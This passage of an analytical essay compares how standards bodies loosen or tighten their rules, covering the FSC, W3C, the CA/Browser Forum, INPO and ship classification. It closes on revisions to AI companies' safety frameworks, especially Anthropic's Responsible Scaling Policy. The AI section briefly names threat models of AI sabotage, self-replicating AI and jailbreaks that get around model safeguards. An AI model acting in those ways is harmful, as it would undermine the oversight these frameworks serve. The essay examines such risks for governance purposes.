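The separate majorities matter because two unanimous chambers make up two thirds of the vote. Without a separate majority in each chamber, industry and social groups could loosen a rule that every environmental member opposed. The requirement gives each interest a veto, but the veto affects the result only when the other chambers are strongly in favour. If just under 50% of one chamber supports a motion, support in the other two must average more than 75% for it to reach two thirds overall. An AI company, by contrast, can usually amend its safety framework on its own.

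The FSC's written criteria had mostly tightened under this structure. The structure faced a much harder test in October 2022, when members met in Bali to vote on Motion 37.

Since 1994 the FSC had refused to certify plantations on land where the applicant had cleared natural forest after that year. Fern's *In seismic shift, Forest Stewardship Council changes certification eligibility cut-off date* (2022) describes the date as setting the FSC apart from other schemes. GlobalSustain's *FSC* (2021) reports that as late as May 2021 the FSC's working group had agreed to keep 1994 as the date after which a company would owe a tough remedy for clearing forest. Motion 37, which the FSC's own board proposed, moved the cut-off to the end of 2020. Companies that had cleared forest between the two dates could now apply if they restored an equal area and made amends to the communities they had harmed.

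Motion 37 won 82.54% of the vote. Preferred by Nature's *Resounding “yes” to motion 37* (2022) gives support as 71.34% in the economic chamber, 86.19% in the social chamber and 90.18% in the environmental chamber. The environmental chamber was supposed to defend forests, but it favoured the motion most, so its veto did not affect the result. Preferred by Nature is a certifier that welcomed the change, and certifiers gain business from new applicants.

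#### Why environmental members wanted the change

One argument for the rule change was fairness. An Indonesian forestry scientist quoted in Mongabay's *With FSC rule change, deforesters once blocked from certification get a new shot* (2022) said that rich countries had finished clearing their forests before the cut-off, while Indonesia had only begun in the 1990s. Sweden had 19.6 million hectares of FSC-certified forest, while Indonesia, more than four times its size, had 3.3 million.

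Supporters also thought that exclusion no longer did any good, because a permanently barred company has no reason to repair anything, while one that wants the label might restore forest or return land to villagers. The acting head of WWF Indonesia called the conditions "a very high bar". Members also passed Motion 45, which strengthened the remedy rules and had to take effect before any company could apply under them.

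The Rainforest Action Network, a founding member of the FSC, led the opposition. It feared the main beneficiaries would be Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) and APRIL, two paper companies that it says had together cleared more than 2 million hectares of Indonesian rainforest. It also doubted the FSC could enforce the remedies. A village in Borneo that had complained to the FSC about a logging group in January 2020 was still waiting for a remedy when the members met.

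The reasons were public and the debate had lasted for years, which counts against calling this erosion. But the pulp industry had lobbied for the change, and the motion's supporters spoke openly of growth. FSC presents the new date as strengthening its commitment to end deforestation. That description fits clearing after 2020, for which there is no way to regain eligibility, but not clearing in the 26 years before.

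The best test of the remedies is whether they replace what the old rule protected, and the early signs are mixed. In July 2025 the FSC let APP resume its remedy process before a related review was finished, according to Mongabay's *Pulp and paper giant APP moves closer to regaining FSC stamp* (2025). A year later APRIL moved the cut-off date in its sourcing policy to the end of 2020 and accepted wood from two suppliers linked to extensive recent deforestation. Mongabay's *Pulp and paper giant APRIL's supplier choices put FSC remedy process to the test* (2026) reports that the FSC was reviewing the policy and was "concerned" that it had to do so.

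APRIL, which was trying to get back into the FSC, used the FSC's own date to justify relaxing a promise it had made in 2015. It told Mongabay that its new date matched both the FSC's and the European Union's deforestation rules, though it could perhaps have cited the European rules alone.

Members have also loosened the rule on intact forests that led the FSC to lose certificates in Russia. The same 2022 assembly allowed national groups to set lower thresholds for protecting intact forest landscapes, subject to extra safeguards, according to Soil Association's *Highlights from the FSC General Assembly 2022* (2022). Three years later, at the assembly in Panama, members passed a motion to move "beyond fixed thresholds", such as the earlier 80% rule, for these forests (FSC, 2025). Outcome-based rules may protect some forests better, but they are harder for outsiders to check.

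The FSC's voting rule therefore stops one interest from loosening the standard against the wishes of another. It can't protect a criterion that all three interests have decided to give up, and perhaps it shouldn't.

### Copy protection and the fear of irrelevance

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes technical standards for the web. In 2017 it had to decide whether to approve Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a common way for browsers to communicate with the software that unlocks copy-protected video. Film studios and Netflix wanted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that an organisation devoted to an open web should not approve technology that restricts what people can do with their own computers. The EFF then proposed a compromise in which participants would have accepted some limits on their conduct, but W3C did not adopt it.

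W3C normally works by consensus. Its rules do not specify how much support that requires, as Day Against DRM's campaign page *W3C sells out the Web with EME* points out. Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's director, approved EME on 6 July 2017. The EFF appealed, which put the decision to a member vote. According to W3C (2017), 108 members supported his decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained.

Excluding abstentions, 108 of 165 votes (65.5%) were in favour of EME. The FSC's overall two-thirds threshold would have required 110, so EME would have failed by two votes. It would also have lacked a quorum, since only 185 of W3C's more than 400 members took part. The EFF resigned from W3C after the vote.

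Berners-Lee argued mainly that rejecting EME would not end copy protection, because studios would keep using it in apps and plug-ins, over which W3C had no influence. In his decision, quoted by InfoQ (2017), he wrote that EME "remains a better alternative for users than other platforms" because browsers offered more security, privacy and accessibility. His argument was about users' safety and only implicitly about whether W3C would still matter. The American record industry's trade association addressed W3C's standing directly in a statement that W3C published, saying approval would "keep W3C at the forefront of innovation and web standards".

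This argument has some merit, because taking part let W3C get security and privacy requirements into the specification, which it could not have done from outside. But W3C itself described EME as "already widely adopted" by the time of the vote. Browser makers could have kept using it whatever the members decided, just as they can impose their own rules on the companies that issue website certificates. So approval mostly added W3C's endorsement to a technology that was already in wide use. In *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*, Streaming Media expected the announcement to change little commercially.

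The argument from irrelevance can justify almost any popular practice, because the case for dropping a principle grows stronger as more companies ignore it. An owner that always accepts this argument will keep its place in the industry but have no principles that anyone could rely on. W3C's defenders could reply that it set a limit, because EME doesn't require copy protection and browsers may leave it out.

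### What rules that are hard to change cost

Standards bodies that require broad agreement are often slow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, decides by consensus. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) links a slowdown in the IETF's production of standards between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain from a standard as the internet became commercial.

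Some delay may be useful. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model standardization as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own proposal until one gives up. If the side with the better proposal is willing to wait longer, delay helps to select it. But delay can do so much harm that picking a proposal at random immediately would be better. In their model, a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both the war of attrition and random choice, even without knowing which proposal is best. Berners-Lee had something like this role at W3C, although his critics did not consider him neutral.

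This research concerns new technical standards, where delay leaves everyone without a common design. When a safety or environmental criterion is already in force, delay keeps it in place while members argue about removing it. Delay also keeps bad or outdated rules in place.

A strict criterion can survive every ballot and still apply to a shrinking share of the building market. Members who lose a vote can leave. After the LEED ballot, a furniture-maker who had voted yes told Architectural Record that his company would drop its USGBC membership and recommend Green Globes to its clients. That was only one company, and the state bans were more serious. New building codes were also set to accept several forest labels, which a wood industry consultant told GreenBiz could make the vote "a moot point".

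Loosening a standard can also drive members out, as when Triodos left the banking alliance and the EFF left W3C. Members who leave for this reason would usually have voted against further loosening, so a narrow win for those who favor it can make later wins easier.

Supermajorities and vetoes also block improvements. At the assembly that approved Motion 37, Motion 30 would have made it compulsory to track the volume of FSC wood through the supply chain, so that a dealer could not sell more certified timber than it had bought. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* reports that the motion won 74% of the overall vote and 90% of the environmental chamber, but failed because 54% of the economic chamber voted against it. Motion 54 would have required companies that advertise an FSC certificate to handle at least some FSC wood. It won 69% of the overall vote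 but failed because 74% of the economic chamber opposed it.

Earthsight campaigns against illegal logging and is a harsh critic of the FSC, but FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms that both motions failed. The economic chamber may have had better reasons than Earthsight allows, since tracking every sale would cost small companies money. At this assembly, the chamber veto, which was designed to stop any one interest from dominating, blocked two measures against false claims that would otherwise have passed. The loosening in Motion 37 would have passed with or without the veto.

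Members returned to volume tracking in 2025 and approved a proposal from the retailer Kingfisher. It calls for an assessment of costs and effects, followed by a roadmap with a target date of 2030 (Robinson, 2025, *FSC General Assembly 2025*). If the FSC keeps to that date, the veto will have delayed the system by several years. Members submitted 42 motions that year and passed 16. Critics of Motion 37 would presumably have welcomed a proposal to protect the integrity of the remedy process, but it did not pass.

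Voting rules can make a standard easier to tighten than to loosen. Under the old organic rule, keeping an exemption took 10 votes, and 6 votes could end it. The drawback of such a rule, as USDA objected, is that a minority can upset established businesses. This may also explain why the rule did not last, because the affected businesses have a strong reason to get the default changed.

The table sets out what each rule stopped and what happened next.

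| Rule | What it blocked | How it was bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| LEED: two thirds of votes cast in a member ballot | The 2010 benchmark, which could have given rival wood labels partial credit | USGBC admitted the labels in 2016 through a pilot credit, without a ballot |
| US organic rules until 2013: an exemption lapses unless two thirds vote to renew it | Continued exemptions for contested substances | USDA reversed the default by publishing a notice |
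| US organic rules since 2013: an exemption stays unless two thirds vote to remove it | Removals that only 6 to 9 of the 15 members support | No easier route, since a petition for removal also needs two thirds |
| FSC: a majority in each chamber and two thirds overall | Compulsory volume tracking and limits on unused certificates, but not the later cut-off date | No bypass; tracking returned in 2025 as a roadmap |
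| W3C: consensus without a fixed threshold, with a member vote on appeal | Nothing in this case, despite 57 votes against | No bypass needed |

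## Standards enforced by parties outside the membership

Voting rules determine what a standard requires of its members, but they can't stop a member from leaving. A gatekeeper, meaning a party outside the certified group, can penalise leaving by refusing market access, insurance or a licence to those who fall short. The independently assigned auditors in Gujarat had a similar advantage, because plants could not legally refuse an audit.

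A sponsor in Lerner and Tirole's model needs only one endorsement, but an organisation that needs approval from several gatekeepers, as companies that issue website certificates do, has to satisfy the strictest of them.

### Website certificates

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to make sure it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It relies on a certificate, a small file that ties the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The bank chooses the authority, usually pays it, and can switch to another.

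New York's garages had the same conflict of interest, but a careless certificate authority can do harm far beyond its own customers, because browsers accept a certificate for any site from any authority they trust. OpenSSF (2023), a foundation for open source security, warned that one authority's failure could compromise communications with any website.

Each major browser maker decides which certificate authorities its software trusts. If a site uses a certificate from any other authority, visitors see a full-page warning. An authority that a major browser maker rejects therefore has little to sell to public websites.

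The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and makers of browsers and other software that relies on certificates, sets the minimum rules. A change needs two thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser side's, not counting abstentions. Each group can therefore block changes the other wants, as in the FSC's chambers.

#### The dispute over certificate lifetimes

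In 2019 a certificate could last up to 825 days. Google proposed a limit of about a year, with support from Apple and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer. A certificate records what was true when the authority issued it, so someone who sells a domain may still hold a certificate they could use to impersonate the new owner. Long lifetimes also keep weak cryptography in use. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) reports that one flawed method took five years to phase out because certificates lasted that long. Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but browsers cannot reliably check for this on every connection.

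Most issuers opposed the change. *Ballot SC22* (Bailey, 2019) explains that Entrust, a large issuer, voted no because nobody had supplied a comprehensive security analysis. It also reports that 81% of the customers who answered a survey by DigiCert, another issuer, opposed the ballot, and that 70% used no automation to replace certificates. Those customers would have had to do the same manual work about twice as often. Website owners have no vote in the Forum, so the issuers were speaking for people who would bear a real burden and who were also their paying customers.

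These are the votes on that ballot and two later ones, without abstentions:

| Ballot | Issuers, for–against | Browser side, for–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: limit of about one year | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| 2020: adopt rules that browser makers had set themselves, including a 398-day limit | 15–4 | 5–0 | Passed |
| 2025: cut the limit in stages to 47 days | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

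In 2019, a CA/Browser Forum proposal to reduce certificate lifetimes received 11 of the 31 issuer votes and needed 21 (*Ballot SC022v2*). A similar attempt had failed in 2017, according to Helme's *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*.

Apple then imposed the limit on its own. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) reports that Apple told a Forum meeting in February 2020 that its Safari browser would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that lasted longer than 398 days. Few site owners would buy a certificate that failed on every iPhone, so Apple's limit came to apply to nearly everyone. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, surveyed the certificate authorities it trusted and found that all of them intended to comply. Mozilla planned to adopt the limit if the Forum did not.

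The Forum voted in July, and CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) lists how members voted. Seven issuers that had voted no ten months earlier, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes. By then they had little to gain from opposing the limit, since Safari would enforce it whatever the Forum decided.

By 2025 open opposition had disappeared. Apple proposed lowering the limit on certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shows five abstentions among issuers and no votes against. The ballot also reduces how long an authority may reuse a check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10.

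Issuers probably agreed partly because they knew browser makers could act alone. But they had also had years to develop automatic renewal, and shorter certificates need not reduce their income. In *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*, SSL.com tells customers that it moved to 198-day certificates in March 2026 and that their annual billing stays the same.

#### Entrust's removal from Chrome

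A browser maker can also stop trusting a certificate authority. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Certificates issued before 12 November 2024 kept working until they expired, which gave websites time to find another supplier.

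Entrust replied in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that it had misinterpreted the Forum's requirements, and that its attempt to correct this had led to more faulty certificates, with faults unrelated to security. That might be a good defence against the charge of endangering users, but it doesn't answer Google's complaint about how Entrust had handled its mistakes over several years. In May 2025 Google announced the removal of two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, in another notice in its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* series.

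Browser makers have good reason to be strict, because they don't depend on certificate fees and their own users suffer when an impostor gets a certificate. The threat of removal would be less believable against an authority that served a third of all websites, because users might blame the browser for the warnings and switch to another one. Accepting existing certificates until they expire reduces this problem, but it leaves users relying for months on an authority that the browser maker no longer trusts.

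### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO's members are the operators it inspects. They fund it, and its board consists of utility chiefs and INPO's own chief executive. The outside parties are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can take away a plant's licence, and to some extent the insurers.

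INPO goes further than most clubs in examining its members. It has a staff of 300 and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with one of its executives. Teams that include people from other plants inspect each plant. When they find a serious gap in performance, INPO documents the gap and its causes and works with the plant to close it. INPO also collects the same operating data from every plant, so it can compare plants between visits.

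Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the classic account of how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) put pressure on nuclear plant operators. INPO rated each plant, and at a yearly meeting its president showed the chief executives one another's ratings by name. A chief executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues whose businesses he was putting at risk. The book's title refers to the companies' belief, after Three Mile Island, that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

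Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners also share the cost of a very large accident at anyone's plant. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than*, calls this a "suicide pact". Conditions are close to ideal for firms to police one another, because INPO has only 22 members, each would lose a great deal from another's carelessness, and none can easily move a reactor out of the industry.

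Shaming by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, did not always work. According to Rees, INPO criticised managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the top two executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depends partly on the presence of a government regulator.

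#### What insurers add

INPO writes in its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that its evaluations affect members' insurance rates. Devanney, who admires INPO and has a low opinion of the NRC, believes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

An insurer wants strict standards because it pays for the damage, but insurance does not always improve safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that insurance makes a company less careful by covering some of its losses, and reduces harm overall only if the insurer's monitoring more than makes up for this. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. Trout works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the answer, though he discusses these failures fairly. Nuclear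 operators avoid some of these problems because they own their main property insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, so if it undercharges a careless plant, the other owners bear the cost.

#### How much INPO achieved, and who can tell

American plants run much more reliably than they did in 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 MIT modelling, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every American operator has belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its own requirements after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Strictness also saves operators more money than it would in most industries. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

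The system has missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC treats this as an example of what can develop when a plant's culture neglects safety. INPO's inspections, which look beyond compliance with the regulations, ought to catch that kind of neglect.

Critics object most to the secrecy. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, sued the NRC to obtain INPO's reports on safety incidents. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they know nobody will use their words against them. That is probably true, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to judge how strict INPO is.

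For example, INPO aims to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for incidents that can precede more serious ones. Its January 2025 chapter for the NRC calls this goal "challenging". A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten every annual target. Both statements can be true if the early targets were easy, but outsiders can't check this without the underlying figures.

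INPO's position could weaken because several start-ups developing new reactors have held back from joining. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An accident at any of the other eight would also harm established operators. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the eight, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

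The NRC is planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's own strong safety culture, and he calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But if Rees is right, nuclear operators heed INPO's demands partly because the NRC might step in, so the NRC may make INPO less effective if it relies on INPO's reviews as a reason to do less itself.

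### Ship classification societies

A shipowner has much more freedom to choose an inspector than a nuclear operator does. Private inspection of ships goes back to the eighteenth century, when London insurers set up what became Lloyd's Register to find out which vessels were sound. A modern classification society writes technical rules for hulls and machinery, surveys ships at regular intervals and tells owners what they must repair and by when. Insurers and cargo owners usually insist on a certificate from a reputable society. Many governments also let the societies carry out official safety surveys for them.

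A shipowner pays the classification society and can move to another, so an owner facing a large bill for new steel has a reason to look for a society that will ask for less. The leading societies, which belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), have agreed rules to prevent this. The old society passes on the ship's record, including any overdue surveys and repairs, and the new one may not issue its certificate until the owner has dealt with the overdue items. An older ship also needs a more thorough survey when it joins the new society.

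Suppose a society has told the owner of a 22-year-old tanker to replace a corroded bulkhead by June. If the owner moves to another IACS member in March, the new society learns about the bulkhead and must enforce the deadline. An owner who waits until July must finish the repair before switching. But the rules cover only repairs that a surveyor has already ordered, not corrosion that the old society overlooked. An owner can still try a society outside IACS, at the risk of losing insurance and customers.

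The tanker *Erika* moved from Bureau Veritas to the Italian classification society RINA in 1998. In December 1999 it broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. French courts convicted RINA along with the oil company Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. The *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002 with a valid certificate from the American Bureau of Shipping. Spain sued the society in the United States and lost because it could not show that the society had been reckless. Societies therefore risk punishment after a disaster, but victims may not be able to get compensation from them.

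Two wrecks are weak evidence about ordinary surveys, but port inspections cover far more ships. Under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, European countries and Canada inspect foreign vessels and detain unsafe ones until the owner repairs them. They also publish how often each society's ships are detained for faults the society should have caught. The societies differ considerably on this measure, though part of the difference may come from the age and type of ships they survey. Ships from societies with poor records are inspected more often, so an owner who chooses a lenient society can lose time in port.

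Governments control this sanction and have a clear reason to use it, since the oil would wash up on their own beaches. The European Union can also fine a classification society or withdraw its recognition, which would stop it from doing official surveys for member states. But a port inspector with a few hours on board can find a broken lifeboat winch, not examine the steel inside a loaded cargo tank. The owner of a bad ship can also send it to regions where inspections are rarer. A certificate authority can't avoid checks this way, because it can't choose which browsers its customers' visitors use.

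### Power without a vote

Apple's decision in 2020 improved security by overriding a vote. Bailey (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, objected that the Forum was meant to collect practices that issuers and browser makers agreed on, and was now copying a rule it had rejected. Even Cisco, which had voted for shorter lifetimes in 2019 and still supported them, abstained. Purvis (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, explained that Cisco worried about the precedent and its effect on future collaboration.

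Mozilla answered that the Forum's rules are only a minimum. In *Ballot SC31*, Wilson wrote that browser makers set their own policies, and quoted Mozilla's right to remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason". Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) likewise reserves decisions to Google's "sole discretion". But Google accepts that nobody, itself included, can exempt an issuer from the Forum's requirements. A browser maker that follows this policy can tighten the common standard by itself but can't loosen it.

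Discretion causes problems even when the gatekeeper's aims are good. After Apple's announcement, Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, pointed out that issuers understood longer-lived certificates to violate Apple's policy, but that Apple's public notice did not say so. He asked the company to publish the rule. Issuers shouldn't have to ask what the penalty is, since their whole business may depend on it.

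Browser makers also have interests of their own. Google issues certificates as well as judging other issuers, and short lifetimes favour issuers with good automation over those that sell help with manual renewal. There is no good evidence that Google has retaliated against issuers who opposed the 398-day limit. Entrust was the most vocal opponent before Chrome stopped trusting its certificates, and Chunghwa Telecom voted against the limit in 2019, but so did nearly two thirds of the issuers who took a side. Google based its case against Entrust on public incident reports. However, a browser maker's policy would allow it to punish an opponent if it wanted to.

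In 2023 this became a political dispute over a European Union plan to make browsers recognise certain certificates from issuers that member states had approved. European Signature Dialog (2023), an issuers' lobby, argued that browser makers should not be able to "act unilaterally and impose their own policy preferences". A few days earlier, OpenSSF had warned that the law might force browsers to accept issuers they had already removed for repeated failures. The lobby was right to raise accountability, but the law would have protected its members from the only parties that had been willing to punish them.

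ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, proposed a compromise. According to iTnews Asia's *EU row over certificate authority mandates continues*, it wanted to let browsers reject individual bad certificates and to have a transparent body handle decisions to withdraw trust. That body would need to work fast, since a compromised authority can do damage within hours. Port inspection offers a workable model, because an owner can appeal against a detention but the ship normally stays in port while the appeal is heard. A browser maker could likewise block an authority at once and then defend its reasons to an independent reviewer.

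## How AI companies' safety frameworks have changed between versions

Unlike browser makers, AI companies have no shared minimum standard to meet when they rewrite their frontier safety frameworks, apart from what a few recent laws require. They can strengthen or weaken their commitments, and the leading companies have often done both in the same version.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces these frameworks to 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea. Twelve companies have since published one. These four have the best-documented revisions:

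| Company | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (September 2023), 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026), 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (December 2023), 2 (April 2025), with a rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025), 3.1 (April 2026) |
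| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft (February 2025), final (August 2025) |

### Anthropic's pause commitment and its exceptions

Anthropic built its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The central promise, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

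The exception to this promise was narrow at first. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0 extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

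In the changelog, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reproduces, the company explains eleven changes in version 2.0 but not this one. Several of the eleven made the policy less specific:

- Anthropic would run its full set of tests every six months instead of every three, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had quadrupled.
- A threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Reaching it now led to more testing.
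- Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and the threshold, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number.
- For ASL-3, it specified the results that safeguards had to achieve and no longer the measures themselves.

Other changes made the policy stricter, including a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic revised its framework twice more in the spring of 2025, shortly before it first needed ASL-3. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that keeping it would add unnecessary complexity. Without that promise, Anthropic could reach ASL-3 before deciding what would make it pause next. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had earlier cited what seems to be the same promise when a critic complained that nobody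 could tell when the company would pause.

On 14 May, Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security has to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a government's control. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. But a single theft might be enough to give large numbers of people an unguarded model, since the thief could publish it.

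### What version 3.0 replaced

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version kept the ASL-3 protections already in place and divided everything else into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

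The table summarises the two sets as they stood in July 2026.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threat | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
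| Sabotage organisations that rely on it heavily | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of AI development, test alignment, and publish the findings with outside review | A strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

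The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for protecting AI models, and level 4 is meant to stop theft by governments. The old policy required level 4 at a later threshold, but the current policy lists it only in the right-hand column.

Two kinds of publication are supposed to compensate. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it considers the risk worth taking. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development. Anthropic can miss these goals without breaking the policy, but it promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower goals just because it missed them.

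Williams and Freund noticed some less prominent removals. Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the policy without explanation, as did cyber operations, which had never been a full category but were under "active assessment". Six months later, OpenAI's next model reached the top of that company's danger scale for cyber operations.

### Anthropic's argument and two replies

Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem because society's overall risk of catastrophe depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. A company's promise to keep its own risk acceptable regardless of what others do might therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes this situation has not arisen but considers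 it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) writes that the capability thresholds in the old one turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

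Governments had meanwhile acted slowly, and the higher safety levels looked very hard for one company to reach. RAND calls its own level 5 "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intention. Williams and Freund report as a further reason that the company had an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, since crossing one could force a pause.

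These problems are serious, but the wider 2024 exception already covered cases where a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic did not need to drop the commitment to avoid them. Anthropic changed the default, much as the USDA did for organic exemptions. Strong safeguards used to apply unless Anthropic invoked the exception and publicly admitted the danger. Now the more modest plans apply unless competitors do better or Anthropic has a clear lead.

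Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the exception when it mattered, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because relying on the exception would tempt the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

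Even so, they expect the change to make the release of a dangerous model more likely. A pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act, and other companies may now weaken their frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Finally, they argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

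Mowshowitz is mainly concerned with trust. He agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, and he does not think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. But people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, a critic he quotes at length, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz thinks the only thing that ever enforced such a promise was the anger that would follow if the company broke it, so he does not accept that anger as a reason to stop making promises.

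Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn. He said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Drake Thomas, another employee, considers version 3.0 the better policy but says that the company and many of its staff showed poor judgement in presenting the early commitments as far more "ironclad" than they were.

Thomas also recalls that in January 2025 staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0. If he is right, people at Anthropic were already considering a policy without the old commitment when the company published versions 2.1 and 2.2, which kept it.

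This history only partly fits the optimistic theory about promises. The commitment led Anthropic to develop better filters against biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic gave up the pause commitment when the next stage looked likely to be much more burdensome.

### Changes since version 3.0

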